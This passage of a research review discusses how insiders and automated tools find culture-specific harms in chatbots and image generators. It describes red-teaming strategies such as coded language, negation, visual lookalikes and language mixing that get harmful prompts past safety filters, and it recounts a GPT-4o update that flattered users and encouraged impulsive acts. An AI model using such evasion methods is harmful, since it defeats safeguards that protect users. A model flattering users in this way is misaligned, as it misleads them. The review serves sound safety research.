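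One blind participant explained that cars going straight in the nearest lane protect a pedestrian from cars turning left, and described waving a hand forward to warn drivers turning right. A sighted participant pretending to be blind also described listening for traffic, but much of that account was about the crossing's button, beeps and spoken countdown. A chatbot that gave a blind user the sighted participant's version would sound competent, and a sighted tester could easily miss what it had left out.

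### Does a training corpus count as immersion?

A language model is trained on writing from far more communities than any person could live in. Collins and Thorne don't see learning from text as an obstacle in itself, since they count emails and text messages as conversation once people know each other face to face. The problem is that the model rarely gets this kind of text. A family's group chat in Kano would be a good place to learn what worries parents there, but families don't usually publish their chats.

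The text that a model does get may come mostly from outsiders, which is how Wang and colleagues explain why models often sound like outsiders. Suppose that a model's training data contains 1,000 accounts of how blind people cross roads, 950 by sighted authors and 50 by blind ones. Those 50 are more than most sighted people ever read, and they would teach a sighted reader a great deal. But if the model reproduces the typical account, it will describe the beeps. To draw on the 50 accounts by blind authors, it needs a way to separate them from the rest. A developer could ask the model what sighted people usually get wrong about how blind people cross roads, because blind authors may well have written to correct those mistakes.

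Reading also differs from immersion because nobody corrects the reader. A newcomer who uses the wrong greeting sees people wince and learns from it. Companies give models feedback during later training, but it may not come from the community concerned. Collins and Evans add that a language learned only through talk would decay or become distorted without continued contact with the people who practise what it describes. A model's training data stops at some date, so it doesn't include what the community says afterwards.

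Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, also objects that the internet is not the sum of human knowledge. Children first learn what is true and how to behave from a few people they trust and meet the wider range of opinion later, whereas a model gets the whole range at once. The model may not be able to tell a community's ordinary beliefs from those of a noisy fringe, because the amount of text about a belief is a poor guide to how many people hold it. A model asked about taboos in Kano might therefore repeat a taboo that one blogger invented and leave out one that is common knowledge there. *More problems of large language models in comparison with human* (2026), a follow-up, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information.

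Physicists face a similar problem with fringe science. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave specialists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard way of building detectors. They decided not to pursue it, partly because of its style and partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgments mostly through conversation in small, closed groups, which models can't join.

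In April 2025, they also tried a new puzzle on 20 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are now old. The puzzle was based on a famous game in which a contestant tries to find a car in one of three boxes, and the other two hold goats. In the new version, the players had survived an apocalypse. Every model gave the standard advice for winning the car, but all ten people whose answers counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat.

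The comparison wasn't entirely fair. Collins and Thorne left out four other people's replies, and they first explained the original puzzle to the human participants, which may have hinted at a twist. They expected later models to succeed once people had discussed the new puzzle in writing, and concluded that models fail at questions nobody has written about. That conclusion is too broad, since models have now proved theorems that no mathematician had proved before. But a computer can check a proof without belonging to any community. It can't check in the same way whether a greeting insults a widow, because that depends on how she and her neighbours take it.

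Collins leaves open the possibility that machines could acquire this kind of knowledge. The 2024 paper suggests that models might get something like a child's early socialisation if they became good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in a group of physicists to learn from their conversations, but expect that it would still lack the general physics training that comes first. They also warn that large amounts of recorded speech would be hard to control.

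The imitation game could measure how much tacit knowledge models have learned. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) designed a version in which a language model, given ten years of one person's messages, poses as that person to a friend or colleague. In a version for communities, parents in Kano could question both a neighbour and a model about bedtime stories.

### Who thinks to ask?

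Standpoint theory gives a deeper reason to doubt that more text would be enough. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it from Marx's ideas about class. It holds that people's social position affects what they can come to know, because people notice what they have to deal with. Those with little power must learn how the powerful think to keep a job or stay safe, while the powerful can often manage without learning much about them. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described how Black women who worked as servants in white American homes came to understand those families up close while remaining outsiders. The blind people who passed as sighted fit the same pattern.

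If this is right, a model could contain all the relevant facts and still fail to connect them, because it never has to cross the road or calm a frightened child. A developer can tell it to look for dangers to blind pedestrians, but then the developer has supplied the question, and standpoint theory is largely about who thinks of the question.

Standpoint theory doesn't imply that every insider sees more than an outsider. The philosopher Alison Wylie, who defends the theory, rejects the ideas that disadvantaged people automatically know better and that members of a group share some fixed nature. Defenders usually say that people achieve a standpoint by thinking together about their circumstances, rather than simply inheriting one. Disadvantaged people can also miss a harm because they are used to it. Someone who has heard a certain joke all their life may no longer notice the cruelty in it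 that a visitor notices at once.

The weaker group does not always understand the stronger one better. Collins reports that in imitation games in South Africa, white people understood Black people much better than Black people understood white people, although researchers had argued the opposite about the United States. Collins suggests changing power relations might explain this.

Members of a group also differ in age, wealth, religion and much else, and often disagree about what is harmful, as the judges in *DisaBench* did. A developer who treats one insider's answers as the community's view makes much the same mistake as one who relies on a single persona.

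### Harms without a name

Some harms are hard to report even for the people who suffer them. In the 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "hermeneutical injustice" when people can't make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concept. The lack is an injustice rather than bad luck when it arises because their group had little say in shaping the shared language.

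Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened and gave "personal" reasons. The authorities rejected her claim. Wood later met other women with similar stories, and together they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

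A language model trained on everything in print in 1970 would have been very unlikely to list sexual harassment as a harm. But it might have noticed a pattern that people missed in the letters and diaries of women who had never met, even without a name for it. Le Jeune and colleagues' method of counting associations in stories also works without a name for what it finds. But somebody has to record the experience in enough detail, and Wood's claim recorded only that her reasons were personal.

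Critics of Fricker, including the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, reply that marginalised groups often do have words for what happens to them, and that more powerful people ignore those words. If a group already has a term, a model used for automated testing could find it in the group's own writing and show it to a developer who would never have read that writing. The model has much less to work with if nobody has a term yet. New AI products will probably create more of these unnamed harms, because people are unlikely to have a word for something that no machine has done to them before.

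### What an automated tester would miss

These accounts make different predictions, and so they recommend different remedies:

| Account | What an automated tester would miss | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Polanyi | Harms that people recognise on sight but can't describe | Many examples that insiders have labelled |
| Relational knowledge | Harms that nobody has written down | Asking people and recording the answers |
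| Somatic knowledge | Advice that fails only when somebody acts on it | Having practitioners try the advice |
| Collective knowledge | Harms that depend on changing social situations | Continued contact with the community |
| Interactional expertise | Harms to groups whose own conversations are scarce in the training data | More of those conversations |
| Standpoint theory | Problems that only the people affected have reason to ask about | Letting those people choose what to test |
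| Hermeneutical injustice | Harms that have no shared name yet | Bringing people together to compare experiences |

Developers could test some of these predictions against each other. They could give a current model a large collection of private conversations from a community, with its members' consent, and compare the harms the model lists with those other members report after using a new chatbot. If the model did about as well as a second team of insiders, the main obstacle would have been access to the right text. If it still missed the harms that members discovered only by using the chatbot, standpoint theory and Fricker's account would explain the result better, and collecting more text would not solve the problem.

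## Would an automated judge recognise the harm once it appeared?

An attack generator may provoke a harm that only insiders would notice, but the attack counts as a success only if the judge flags it. Suppose a generator sends 1,000 prompts to the chatbot that writes bedtime stories for families in Kano. Of the resulting stories, 100 contain violence and another 20 contain a cat that parents there would find sinister. An automated judge flags 90 of the violent stories and one of the cat stories.

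The developer's records then show 91 successful attacks, although the generator provoked 120 harmful stories. If people review only the flagged stories, they will see a single cat and may well dismiss it as a false alarm. A generator that learns from the judge's verdicts will also drop the prompts that led to cats, because the judge almost never flagged those stories. A bigger budget wouldn't help, since the generator had already found the harm.

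### Six regional judges and a general one

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest test of whether a model can act as this kind of judge. It uses 10,709 prompts for image generators, each describing an everyday scene with a harmful meaning in one of six world regions. One is of a man in a bright green cap beside his wife and her colleague. In China, people use a green hat to mock a man whose wife is unfaithful. Another is of a garlanded cow being led into a butcher's yard, which would offend many Hindus. A further 2,648 prompts served as controls and described harms anyone can see, such as a man pointing a gun at a shop clerk.

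A language model drafted the candidate harms from catalogues of hate symbols, legal records, academic work and lists of censored words. Each harm had to appear in at least two independent sources. After human checks, 1,452 culture-specific harms remained, and a model turned each into about seven prompts.

One model, Qwen3.5-27B, then acted as seven judges. Six had the persona of a cultural anthropologist, with a paragraph about one region's history, religion, taboos and coded references. The seventh, the general judge, was told it had no particular cultural background and should use only widely shared knowledge. All seven read a description of each scene and rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly it was an example of a named type of harm, such as political or religious harm.

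| Prompts | Judge for the matching region | General judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific | 7.74 | 6.92 | +0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

Because the scores for the controls match, the personas can't simply have made the judge harsher. The difference was largest for political harm, at one to about two points depending on the region, and it disappeared for self-harm and fraud. Overall, the difference was smallest in Europe (0.55), where many of the prompts used neo-Nazi codes known worldwide, and largest in North America (1.25).

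Each regional judge mainly recognised the harms of its own region. It scored prompts from that region higher than the average of the other five judges, by between 0.58 points for South Asia and 1.35 for North America. Judges with a persona from the wrong region did no better than the general judge, which had no regional persona. On prompts from Asia and the Middle East, the European and North American judges averaged 6.71, and the general judge averaged 6.70.

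A developer who uses a panel of such judges therefore shouldn't average their scores. On the North American prompts, the matching judge gave 7.52 and the other five averaged 6.17, so the whole panel averages about 6.4, only slightly above the general judge's score of about 6.3. Taking the highest score would keep harms that only the matching judge detects, but it would also keep every false alarm.

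### Knowledge that the model did not use

All seven judges were the same model, so the result suggests that the model contained insider knowledge it didn't use without a cultural prompt. But the personas also supplied some knowledge. The North America paragraph, for example, included the neo-Nazi number code 1488, which appears in some of the prompts. Jang and colleagues therefore removed every prompt whose code or theme appeared in the matching persona's paragraph, about a third of the total, and the difference fell from 0.82 to 0.63. For the remaining prompts, the model had to make the specific connection itself.

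The regional judges' instructions, unlike the general judge's, also told them to consider subtle and coded forms of harm, so they may simply have looked harder. To test this, the researchers changed only the regional paragraph in the East Asian judge's instructions.

| Paragraph given to the East Asian judge | Average score on East Asian prompts |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 7.67 |
| None | 7.45 |
| Europe | 7.16 |

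The wrong paragraph lowered the score, so the content clearly mattered. Jang and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from cultural knowledge and not from the instruction to look for hidden meanings. Their results support only part of this, because the right paragraph added 0.22 points compared with no paragraph, whereas the East Asian judge had scored 0.95 points above the general judge in the main experiment. Much of that larger difference may have come from the persona and the instruction.

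A small pilot with 120 prompts suggests the same. The researchers told every judge, including the general one, to consider coded meanings, and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The difference between the regional and general judges disappeared (−0.10). When the researchers removed both instructions, it was 0.59. They regard the hint about coded meanings as a flaw because it tells the general judge what to look for, and they left it out of the main experiment. For a developer, its effect may be the most useful finding, because adding one general sentence takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing which region a harm belongs to. GPT-3 also explained many more dog whistles after a hint that the words had a secret meaning. But the pilot changed two instructions at once, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

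The general judge also clearly detected some of the harm. It gave the supposedly ordinary scenes an average of 6.92, higher than its average for the controls, probably because the task named the type of harm. Asking a judge to rate how strongly a man in a green cap is an example of mockery hints that the cap may be significant. Judges in real use rarely get this clue, so they would probably miss more than the 0.82 points suggest, as the researchers acknowledge.

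Deployed safety filters missed a great deal, but culture explains only some of it. Llama Guard 4 blocked slightly more of the culture-specific prompts (54.4%) than of the controls (50.5%). It did worst on religious harm, blocking 37%. In a separate test, the filters of five image generators let through 96.3% of a sample of culture-specific prompts, but also about 88% of the controls. Some of the harms they missed were as obvious as a man with a gun, which suggests more basic problems than ignorance of local customs.

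The pattern appears in more than one model. On the East Asian prompts, a regional persona raised GPT-5.5's scores by 0.58 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.82, though it also raised their scores for the controls by 0.25 and 0.18. It made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model that may have had little relevant knowledge to draw on. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which probably know more of the codes but may not use that knowledge without a hint.

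### What the reviewers could and could not do

People checked both the candidate harms and the prompts. For each region, two student researchers judged every candidate harm, and at least one of them was a native speaker of one of the region's languages. Their agreement was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a model wrote the prompts, student researchers screened them all, and 26 volunteers from outside the team reviewed those that remained. The team dropped any prompt that no native speaker confirmed was harmful in its region.

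This is more checking than most benchmarks of this size receive, but there were few reviewers for the amount of material. One Brazilian and one Argentine covered all of South America, which has 1,893 prompts in the final set. Nobody from Japan took part, although the East Asian prompts include Japanese material.

Jang and colleagues do not report what share of the model's drafts the native-speaker reviewers rejected, and say only that a log accompanies their code. The rejection rate matters for how much of this work can be automated. A model could write culture-specific attacks almost unaided if reviewers rejected only one draft in twenty, but if they rejected most of them, people would have to sort through many invented offences.

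The reviewers could remove harms but not add any. A harm needed at least two written sources to enter the collection, and the researchers also removed harms whose meaning people dispute. The cat's eye would have been excluded for at least two reasons: Africa isn't one of the six regions, and the students disagreed about the picture. The experiment therefore measures how well a model applies knowledge that is already in print, and provides no evidence about harms that exist only in conversation or memory.

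### The same request in two languages

A judge may also fail because it doesn't recognise a word. Many of the students who tested image generators in India, Nigeria and Ghana mixed languages within a prompt, as people there often do in conversation. Rastogi and colleagues ran these prompts through two text filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, both now old, then translated the non-English words into English and ran the prompts again.

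| Filter's verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe only in mixed languages | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, but passed 39% of those when they were written in mixed languages. Perspective API passed 25% of the prompts it had flagged in English. One prompt, which asked for a man serving raw pork in a "masjid", passed with that word but was flagged when translation changed it to "mosque".

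Mixing languages can get harmful requests past a filter, as Rastogi and colleagues conclude, but it also changed almost as many verdicts from safe to unsafe. For example, a request for a man holding "igiya" counted as unsafe, but the same request with the word translated as "rope" did not. The share of flagged prompts barely moved, from 5.46% to 4.90% for ShieldGemma and from 20.93% to 20.63% for Perspective API. Mixing languages therefore mainly made the filters less reliable, and only slightly more lenient. An attacker can still exploit this by trying both versions and keeping whichever one passes.

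In the team's test of an image classifier, ShieldGemma 2, the classifier passed 85% of the pictures that students had labelled sexually explicit, although it is built to detect sexual content, and only 49% of those they had labelled violent. Different standards of modesty may explain part of this, since one student had objected to two people sharing an umbrella. The classifier also flagged half of the pictures that students had reported for stereotypes or bias. It has no category for these, so it must have flagged them for something else. This means that students and the classifier often flagged the same picture for different reasons.

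### Giving the judge the rule

If a judge hasn't learned a local norm, a developer can give it the norm in writing. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in ten African languages. It started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written for an earlier Google project. The experts included doctors, teachers, religious leaders, bankers and lawyers. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

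GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations for each question, one where the chatbot followed the rules and one where it broke at least one. Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The judge had to identify which conversations broke the rules.

The researchers tested 15 models, all now old, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of violations a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

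| Judge | Everything in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

In English, all seven general-purpose models scored above 94. They could apply a rule about Nigerian smokers when given it, whether or not they would have generated it themselves. Llama Guard 3 scored far lower because it uses its own fixed list of harms and can't take in a new rule. An attack generator has a similar limitation when its grid has no row for a harm.

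Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules were in English than when they were in the same African language as the conversation. A developer testing a chatbot in Hausa would therefore probably get better results by leaving the judge's rules in English. Special safety training didn't reliably help. When everything was in an African language, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78.3, compared with 75.4 for the ordinary model it was built on, but the larger version scored 52.0, compared with 64.6 for its base model.

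Some of the drop may be due to translation errors that the filtering missed, which could make a judge look worse than it is. The researchers scored each translation automatically and kept only the pairs in which both the rules and the conversation scored above 70%. This removed three quarters of the Igbo test pairs. They chose the cut-off after one native speaker in each of four languages had reviewed 20 pairs, but no native speaker did this for the other six.

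The experts had no role after the questions. The study counted a conversation as a violation if a model had been asked to write one, and no expert, such as a doctor in Kano, had to read it and object. The violations may also have been easy to spot, which would help explain the near-perfect scores in English. The study gives good evidence that current methods can turn a stated norm into a working test, but it does not show that the models' rules capture what the experts were worried about.

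### Toxic or ableist?

Even without a written rule, a judge's verdict can depend on the question the developer asks it. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments, mostly from social media, and 25 comments that were not ableist. They asked 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people in the United States, as well as four language models, to rate the comments from 1 to 10, separately for toxicity and ableism. The table gives the average ratings for the ableist comments.

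| Rater | How toxic? | How ableist? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |

Disabled people gave the comments almost the same ratings for toxicity and ableism. GPT-4 and Claude rated the comments well below disabled people's level for toxicity, and above it for ableism. The models could evidently recognise a good deal of ableism, but they didn't fully count it as toxic. A red-teaming judge usually gets a general question about harm, so its ratings may be more like the toxicity ratings.

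Three ordinary toxicity classifiers did much worse. The paper's text gives their average as 2.46, which conflicts with the range of 3.34 to 4.03 in its table. All of these figures are far below disabled people's 7.07.

On ableism, GPT-4 and Llama came closer to disabled people's average ratings than non-disabled raters did, so a developer choosing between a model and a random outsider as judge could reasonably prefer the model. But the models still made large errors on individual comments. One comment told an autistic person to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart". Disabled people rated its toxicity 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Models had the most trouble with well-meant remarks like this one, which contain no hostile words. Outsiders would also be less likely to report these remarks than any others.

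The models also overestimated ableism. One commenter explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still does damage. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama rated it 6.0. A judge like this would label a disabled person's objection to a slur as ableist, and training a chatbot on its ratings could teach the chatbot to avoid the subject.

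The models were at some disadvantage because the human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism and the models did not. All of the models are also old. Disabled participants found the models' explanations vague and judgmental, whereas those in Smith, Chilton and Bragg's later study preferred GPT-4o's explanations to human ones. Newer models would probably also rate the comments better. But each comment had only six or seven disabled raters on average, and they often disagreed, so no model could match all of them.

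### When testers felt that something was off

Automated scores can also outweigh an objection that people have already raised. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

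Before the release, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Employees who specialise in how models behave had also talked to it, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

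OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although staff had discussed the risk. The evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and the company released the model even though testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call" and acknowledges that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks".

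The case illustrates Polanyi's point that people can recognise a problem before they can say what it is. An automated judge needs a question to answer, and nobody had yet worked out that the judge should ask whether the model flattered people too much. The testers were OpenAI employees, not members of an affected community, so the case is not direct evidence about insiders.

The users in the A/B test were people too, so this was not simply a case of machines overruling people. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that the ratings had probably helped to cause.

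OpenAI has since promised to let such qualitative signals block a release even when the metrics look good. It is hard to judge from one failure how often it should do so, and the account doesn't give the number of earlier updates that also felt slightly off to someone but caused no trouble. If the company recorded these impressions before every release and compared them with what users later reported, it could learn whose impressions are reliable.

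## What happens when insiders and automated tools work together?

A developer can combine insiders and programs by having people supply the ideas and check the results while a language model does the repetitive work in between. Several teams have tried versions of this, but the people in most of their experiments were online volunteers or professional testers, not insiders.

### Seven ways to vary a prompt

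Quaye and colleagues call their method Seed2Harvest. The seeds were prompts from the *Adversarial Nibbler* contest, which had collected 3,748 different prompts over four rounds. Sexual prompts outnumbered hateful ones by eight to one, so the researchers picked 250 each for sexual content, violence, hate and bias, from as many contributors as possible. They also sorted the contributors' explanations of their attacks into seven strategies.

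| Strategy | What the prompt does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coded language | Uses a euphemism | "Party favors" for drugs |
| Double entendre | Uses a phrase with a second meaning | "Cleavage", in rock or on a body |
| Demography | Changes the group | "Black man" becomes "Hispanic man" |
| Geography | Changes or adds a place | "A boss" becomes "a boss in West Africa" |
| Negation | Asks for something to be left out | An accident "without graphic imagery" |
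| Vagueness | Leaves the details to the image generator | "Friday prayers" |
| Visual similarity | Names a harmless lookalike | Ketchup for blood |

Negation in prompts works because image generators often ignore words such as "without". The vague prompt "Friday prayers" produced pictures of Muslims only, although other faiths also hold Friday services.

Four language models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each wrote five variations of every seed for every strategy. A program grouped each set of 20 by meaning and kept the four that differed most. This should have given 28 new prompts per seed, or 28,000 in total, but the models refused some requests, leaving 27,650. Five image generators, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, then produced more than 138,000 pictures. All of these language models and image generators are now old. The expansion took about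 12 hours of computing, whereas the contest had taken months to produce the seeds.

### What the classifiers counted

The researchers also gave the language models the seeds without the strategies, and the strategies without the seeds, to find out what the human material contributed. Three classifiers checked the pictures. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion's safety filter compares a picture with 17 preset concepts, nearly all of them sexual. Q16 covers inappropriate images more generally, including violence and hate.

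| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Models with seeds only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Models with strategies only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Models with both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

Quaye and colleagues conclude that the combined method is about as effective as people and more consistent than either half alone. Averaged over the three classifiers, the combined method scored 26% and the human prompts scored 25%. But the combined method had the lowest score of the four on both NudeNet and Q16, so the match depends entirely on the Stable Diffusion filter. Without that filter, the averages are 21% for the combined method and 30% for people.

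The comparison is also biased against the models. For the human prompts, the classifiers judged only pictures that contributors had submitted as harmful, but for the expanded set they judged whatever the image generators produced. The human row therefore measures how well the classifiers detect harm more than how well the attacks work. No classifier flagged more than 41% of the submitted pictures.

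The scores are least informative about bias. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged 41% of the pictures from bias seeds, slightly more than the 40% for sexual seeds. Q16, the only one of the three detectors that might detect bias, flagged 6%. A picture of Muslims at prayer contains no nudity for a nudity detector to flag. Someone would have to look at the pictures to know whether the expanded prompts produced thousands of stereotyped ones or hardly any.

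Prompts written from strategies alone scored highest for nudity, which the researchers take as evidence that attacks become narrow without human seeds. The instructions may partly explain this result, because a model with no seed had little to imitate besides the examples they gave. The examples of coded language included euphemisms for prostitution and male anatomy, and one double entendre used the word "climax".

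### From 58 places to 535

The rise from 58 named places in the seeds to 535 in the expanded set is partly due to the larger number of prompts. But the strategies-only set had 1,050 prompts, about as many as the seeds, and contained 130 named places. Its entropy was 5.99, compared with 5.28 for the seeds and 7.48 for the expanded set. So the models named more than twice as many places as people did, without seeing any human prompts. They had instructions to balance the continents, including Antarctica.

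The places that models add to seed prompts contribute little local knowledge. One seed described "a woman in labor with a male doctor working on her", and a model moved the scene to a medical center in Nairobi. A Kenyan midwife might see something wrong in the resulting picture that an outsider would miss, but writing the prompt required no knowledge of childbirth in Kenya.

Some of the strategies would remove the harm that insiders report. A student in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, when fishing is taboo. The harm depends on the combination of people, place and day, so the taboo would no longer apply if a model moved the fishermen to Norway (geography), changed their ethnic group (demography) or shortened the prompt to "fishermen at work" (vagueness). A developer who starts with insiders' prompts would need to tell the model which details to keep. This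 is possible when the insider can state the rule, but much harder when they only know that a picture looks wrong.

In *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) extend the method to two more collections of prompts, I2P and CoPro. They report that attacks stayed about as effective as the human ones, while coverage of places and demographic groups grew about twentyfold on average. They describe this as amplifying human testers instead of replacing them. But the 2025 version acknowledges that a narrow set of seeds may lead the models to repeat its biases. The contest's seeds came from an online crowd with almost no members in Africa. The students' prompts from Ghana, Nigeria and India would make a better test, but they are not among the three collections.

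### When a model summarises what insiders said

Insiders often describe harms in long, untidy answers that somebody has to turn into test material. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could do this. The researchers used an earlier survey of LGBTQ people and a new one of 203 Jewish people, mostly white Americans. Human annotators had extracted short phrases, such as "are greedy", from the answers. The researchers put these into pairs of sentences, such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy", to measure which one a language model gives a higher probability.

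The annotators were ideally members of the community, which meant spending hours reading about violence and hatred towards people like them. Giving the job to a model would have spared them this. The researchers made the task easier for GPT-3.5 by asking it for exactly as many phrases as the annotators had found in each answer.

Its phrases matched the annotators' word for word in 5.4% of cases for the LGBTQ survey and 18.1% for the Jewish one. These figures understate the agreement, because "are greedy" and "care only about money" would count as a mismatch. There is also no figure for how often two human annotators would have matched each other. The researchers therefore read everything the model had written. For the LGBTQ survey, their published percentages correspond to 278 phrases:

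| Verdict | Phrases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 106 | 38.1% |
| Right meaning, but bad grammar | 60 | 21.6% |
| Not in the answer at all | 87 | 31.3% |
| Opposite of the answer | 17 | 6.1% |
| Other errors | 8 | 2.9% |

The model got the meaning right about 60% of the time, eleven times the exact-match rate. It did better on the Jewish survey, where it invented nearly a fifth of its phrases and reversed 3.4%.

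Some of the errors reversed what respondents had said. Lesbians who had described men catcalling them became women who "catcall others". The model reversed 5 of the 17 phrases it took from lesbians' answers, a high rate but a very small sample. The phrases it invented were mostly familiar stereotypes, such as that LGBTQ people "are confused" or that Jews "are manipulative". When respondents mentioned any stereotype about queer sexuality, the model usually wrote "are promiscuous" or something very close to it.

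These errors matter more for discovering harms than you would guess from the percentages. The stereotypes that the model wrongly attributed to the survey do exist, so a reviewer who hadn't read the survey would find them plausible. But a model could have listed them without any survey. A developer who read only the model's summary would miss many of the unfamiliar details that made insiders worth asking.

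The two versions of the test also gave different results. Across 20 small, old language models, scores on the GPT-3.5 version explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the human version for the LGBTQ survey, and 73% for the Jewish survey. Felkner and colleagues conclude that annotators with lived experience are "absolutely essential". Results from GPT-3.5, an old model, with one style of prompt are too little evidence for that, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model.

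The closest recent studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), models sorted interviews with survivors of firearm violence into themes, some of which were invented or stereotypical. Human readers handled African American English better but needed more than ten times as many hours. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) found that errors were concentrated in physical safety, discrimination and income, which people often only hint at. For example, models sometimes recorded a need for education when an interview mentioned children. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of human-robot interaction research, found less agreement between people and models on abstract social themes such as power.

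Researchers who have since adapted the LGBTQ test to other languages still rely on community members. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) translated the American stereotypes into Dutch, had six to nine people judge whether each one was relevant in the Netherlands, and invited respondents to add others. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also combines a translation with new material from queer people in Germany. Insiders could review a model-written list in the same way, spending their time correcting it and filling its gaps instead of writing down what everyone already knows.

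### Eleven professionals and their personas

A tool can also help people while they are testing. *PersonaTeaming* includes a study in which 11 people wrote personas and edited the prompts that a model generated from them. The participants evaluated and red-teamed generative AI professionally. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and did not select them for belonging to an affected community.

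Professional testers often work without insiders. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. None reported doing this work with experts from outside computer science. One interviewee, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because the law was different at home.

Participants in the persona study first spent ten minutes rewriting three harmful requests by hand, then ten minutes using Rainbow Teaming's risk categories and attack styles. In the last half hour, they wrote personas in their own words, chose seed prompts and had the model rewrite those prompts. They could edit the results, ask for suggestions or go back and change the persona.

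Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with their hobbies and background. Their invented characters, such as a spy who had posed as an English teacher in Moscow, tended to have skills that would help an attacker. Participants were more willing to push for harmful content through an invented character. One said that writing "I" felt "too close and I kept pulling back".

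This could be a problem for insiders, who would most naturally use their knowledge to create a persona based on themselves. But many of the harms they notice follow ordinary requests. Someone with agoraphobia can get a frightening list of dangers outside from a chatbot without pushing it towards anything extreme.

All of the participants said the model took their personas in directions they would not have thought of. One had written about being a product designer. From that job, the model came up with a request for a speech arguing against the needs of disabled people, so that the designer could spend less time on accessibility, and the target model complied.

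Participants who edited more of the model's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the one who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. The researchers suggest that refining prompts is more productive than writing more personas. But each edit is another chance to succeed, and time spent on personas leaves less time for editing, so the same pattern could appear even if the personas made no difference. The sample was also tiny, and everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice may have helped.

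The researchers did not count how many kinds of harm people found with and without the tool. They also did not test their advice that, where the stakes are high, someone with standing in a community should review or help write its personas. To measure the tool's effect, researchers could give it to half of a group of parents in Kano and let the other half work by hand for the same time. Other parents could then judge the findings and count the distinct harms each half found.

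### Distress, pay and control

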